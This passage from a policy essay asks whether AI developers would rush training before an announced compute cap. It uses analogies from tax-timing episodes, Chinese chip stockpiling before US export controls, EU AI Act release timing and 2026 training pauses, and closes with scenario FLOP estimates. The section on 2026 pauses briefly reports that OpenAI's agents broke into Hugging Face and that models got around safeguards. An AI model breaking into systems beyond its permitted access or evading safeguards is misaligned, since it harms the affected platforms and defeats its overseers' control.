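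Suppose V is $4 billion and C is $1.2 billion. C is then roughly the revenue Anthropic would lose by moving a tenth of its customer-serving chips to training for three months. If the exemption is secure, rushing pays once the chance of the cap exceeds 30%. If the exemption has a 50% chance of surviving, the chance of the cap has to exceed 60%. The owners of shares and rental houses in the earlier example faced the same kind of threshold.

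V is the hardest of these to estimate, and tax evidence can't help us estimate it. Tax episodes do show how many people act when they would clearly gain by acting, how much doubt reduces that number, and which practical obstacles stop the rest. The response to a cap would also be less gradual, because a taxpayer can sell a few more shares, while a developer mostly decides whether to attempt one very large run.

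### Rivals and small numbers

AI developers compete with one another, whereas one taxpayer's early sale does no harm to another who waits. That competition could make a rush to train before a compute cap larger than any rush in the tax evidence.

Suppose rushing costs each of two developers $1 billion. If only one rushes, it gets a better model and takes $3 billion of profit from the other. If both rush, neither gains from the other and each loses $1 billion. A developer that expects its rival to hold back can therefore make $2 billion by rushing. If it expects its rival to rush, it loses $1 billion by rushing and $3 billion by holding back. Each developer does better by rushing in both cases, but when both rush, each ends up $1 billion worse off than if neither had.

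Observers have already described the voluntary slowdown in these terms. Examples include Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and a Fortune (2026) report of experts' view that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's own effort to stay in front leads others to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei replies to this kind of criticism that competition can also promote safety, because companies copy safety practices that help a rival recruit. None of them was writing about a cap with a set date, but a deadline with an exemption would strengthen the same incentive to race.

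Few companies would be deciding whether to train models before a compute cap, and they would be well informed. Many Danish employees did not respond to the tax change because they didn't know enough about it, but an AI developer has lawyers and lobbyists who would read the cap the day it was published. But company boards in 2012 also had good advice, and most still paid no special dividend.

The small number of AI developers also makes the outcome harder to predict. Millions of investors sold assets in 1986, so one person's decision made almost no difference to the total. But a single developer could account for most of the training moved ahead of a cap. California's billionaire tax raised a similar problem, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin owned almost a quarter of the wealth it would have covered.

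### Reasons to hold back

A developer that rushed would have to train with the methods and chips it had at the time, which would make the model weaker than one trained later. It would also have to trust the government to keep the exemption. Solar companies had begun to rely on one definition of an early start when the government changed it in August 2025. A government that saw AI developers rushing could likewise narrow or withdraw the exemption, and a rush large enough to be worthwhile would be hard to hide.

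Reputation could matter more for AI developers than it did for taxpayers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly asked for slower development, as had many of their employees. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Those evaluators would probably notice if the company suddenly moved half its chips to a single training run.

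The tax record suggests some caution about this argument. Steve Wynn openly gave taxes as the reason for his company's special dividend in 2012, and investors generally welcomed such payments. Companies that legally avoid a new rule may therefore suffer little for it. But a developer that rushed to train before a safety limit would be doing what the limit was meant to prevent, whereas a tax avoider deprives the government of money.

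### Chinese chip orders before US export controls

Chinese technology companies have faced something close to an announced ban on AI hardware several times. In October 2022, the US government barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, including the A800, and buyers expected the government to restrict those too.

The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia A800 chips, about 100,000 of them, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. The US restricted the A800 on 17 October 2023, so at least four fifths of the orders, by value, were due after that date.

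Nvidia said at the time that China usually accounted for 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue. That revenue totalled $10.3 billion in the quarter to July 2023. On that basis, the orders equalled six or seven months of normal Chinese purchases, proportionally about the same as the 1986 rush to sell assets. The part due in 2023 equalled less than a month and a half. Both figures probably overstate the shift, because companies everywhere were trying to buy more AI chips in 2023, regardless of any ban.

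Something similar happened in 2025 with the H20, the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell them there. Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Fear of a ban was only one reason for the orders. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a very popular model, and demand for chips to run it was high.

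Purchases of chipmaking equipment are harder to interpret. In June 2023 the Dutch government announced that ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, would need licences to export some of its advanced models from September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% (about €0.4 billion) in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% (about €2.4 billion) in the third. This rise more likely came from China expanding its chip industry throughout the period, with machines that the rules still allowed, than from a rush to buy before the deadline. ASML said that most of the machines had been ordered in 2022 or earlier, and that it could deliver them because other customers wanted theirs later. If buyers had mainly been bringing purchases forward, sales should also have dropped afterwards, but China's share was still 49% in the first half of 2024, after the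 restrictions had taken full effect.

The chip orders are the better evidence about AI developers. They suggest that a few well-informed companies will try to act early and on a large scale, even before a government publishes the rule. They also suggest that suppliers can meet only a fraction of the demand in time. But a compute cap would restrict the use of stockpiled chips, which an export ban does not.

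### Model releases before the EU deadline

The European Union's AI Act gave developers a reason to release models before 2 August 2025. Companies that released a general-purpose AI model in the EU on or after that date had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP generally had further duties, such as assessing serious risks. Models released earlier had until August 2027 to comply, so releasing a model in July 2025 instead of August would have postponed these duties by two years.

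The largest developers do not seem to have rushed to release models before the 2 August deadline. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and Google offered its Deep Think model to subscribers on 1 August, which would fit a rush. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and OpenAI released two downloadable models the same day and GPT-5, its most important release of the year, on 7 August. OpenAI would probably have released GPT-5 a few days earlier if the extra two years had been worth much.

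There are too few releases here to rule out a small shift, and developers had little to gain by releasing before the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already agreed to follow a voluntary code based on the same duties, and the EU could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. The lack of a rush therefore fits the tax evidence on mild rules. It is weak evidence about how developers would act before a ban, because a developer that missed the date would lose the whole model.

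### Slowing down during the 2026 debate

Developers mostly slowed down while people debated limits in 2026. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow progress. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

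Several training pauses followed. Security failures were a more immediate cause than the letter, though some people in the industry credited it. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Reports describe further pauses or delays at OpenAI in August and September, after models had got around safeguards, though the reports may partly cover the same pause. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* in August that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although there was no formal agreement. By September Altman was discussing a coordinated pause with rival developers.

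Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was prepared to postpone further. Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones.

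A developer that expected a cap early in 2027, with an exemption for finished models, would have had good reason to start in November. The delay therefore suggests that Anthropic did not expect such a cap soon, or that it cared more about security and alignment than about an exemption. The delay does not show how the company would act if a cap date were announced, because nobody had offered a reward for finishing early.

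The delay may also have slowed Anthropic's progress less than it sounds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Using the same model, Lifland estimated that the 14-day waiting period would delay those capabilities by about two to four weeks, if Anthropic keeps to it as its AI models improve.

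Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about Anthropic's motives. One asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time for their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that moving researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice. A third thought that Amodei would not fake a pause unless superintelligence was only months away, since doing so would destroy trust for little gain. If that last argument also applies to a cap, developers would show restraint while the stakes are moderate but rush if one more training run looks decisive.

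### Moving to another kind of training

A compute cap may change what developers train as well as when they train it. After the 2013 tax rise, some American business owners reported more of their profits as active income, which the new surtax did not cover. Developers could similarly put more effort into training that the cap does not cover.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries assumed developers would improve models mainly through larger pretraining runs, when companies were already turning to other methods. Epoch AI points out that the same amount of compute produces different capability gains in different kinds of training. According to Lorica, Anthropic has identified two problems with a limit on pretraining: developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the time to find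 better ways to train.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI as good as the best human AI researchers. In that case, a developer would have much less reason to rush pretraining before a limit took effect, because it could legally keep improving its models afterwards. They still favour the limit as one measure among several.

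A cap on total training compute would close part of this gap if it also covered reinforcement learning. Developers could still find ways to get more out of each operation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from greater efficiency rather than more compute.

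A temporary limit would also give developers a reason to postpone training. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies might use a training pause to generate data for later training. Larsen and colleagues expect that methods discovered but not used during a limit could cause a burst of progress once it ended. British taxpayers similarly delayed income until the 50% rate was cut. Measuring the effect of a temporary cap would therefore require looking for training that developers delayed until after the cap ended, as well as training they did early to avoid it.

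### Three scenarios for six months' notice

The scenarios below illustrate what it would mean for one AI developer to make shifts as large as those in three tax episodes. They are not forecasts.

A hypothetical developer has chips equivalent to 1 million H100s and normally uses 10% of them for final training runs, at 40% utilization. A government announces a cap that will take effect in six months and exempt models finished by then. The developer needs one month to prepare, then puts all its final training into a single run for the remaining five months, without adding to its fleet.

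| Scenario | Tax episode | Months moved | Share of chips used | Size of run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 0 | 10% | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Low | US dividends, late 2012 | 0.4 | 11% | 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Middle | British top incomes before the 50% rate | 2 | 14% | 7.4 × 10²⁶ |
| High | US capital gains, 1986 | 6.5 | 23% | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Physical ceiling | None | 45 | 100% | 5.3 × 10²⁷ |

The low scenario fits a cap that many developers doubt will take effect, or an exemption that they don't trust. Boards in 2012 had only eight weeks in which a tax rise looked almost certain. In the middle scenario, developers behave like British owner-directors, who controlled the timing of their own dividends and had a year's notice. The high scenario assumes a cap as credible as the 1986 tax rise was after the Senate voted that June, when investors had about six months left to act.

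Even the high scenario is far below the ceiling, using less than a quarter of the developer's chips, so a shift of that size is physically possible. The shift might still fail if the developer had no design ready for a run that large or could not get that many chips to work together.

A developer stands to lose more from a ban than taxpayers did from any of these tax rises, so one that fully believed in the cap might go beyond the high scenario. If it used half its chips, it would bring forward 20 months of final training and complete a run of 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. None of the tax episodes shows how likely this is. The low scenario looks the most realistic in late 2026, when a cap has no date and the administration is hostile to one. An enacted cap with a secure exemption would make the high scenario, or something larger, much more plausible.

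If "training" means all of the developer's research computing, and this normally uses half its chips, the ceiling falls to five months. The high scenario would then be impossible, and even the middle one would require the developer to divert 40% of its other chips from serving customers.
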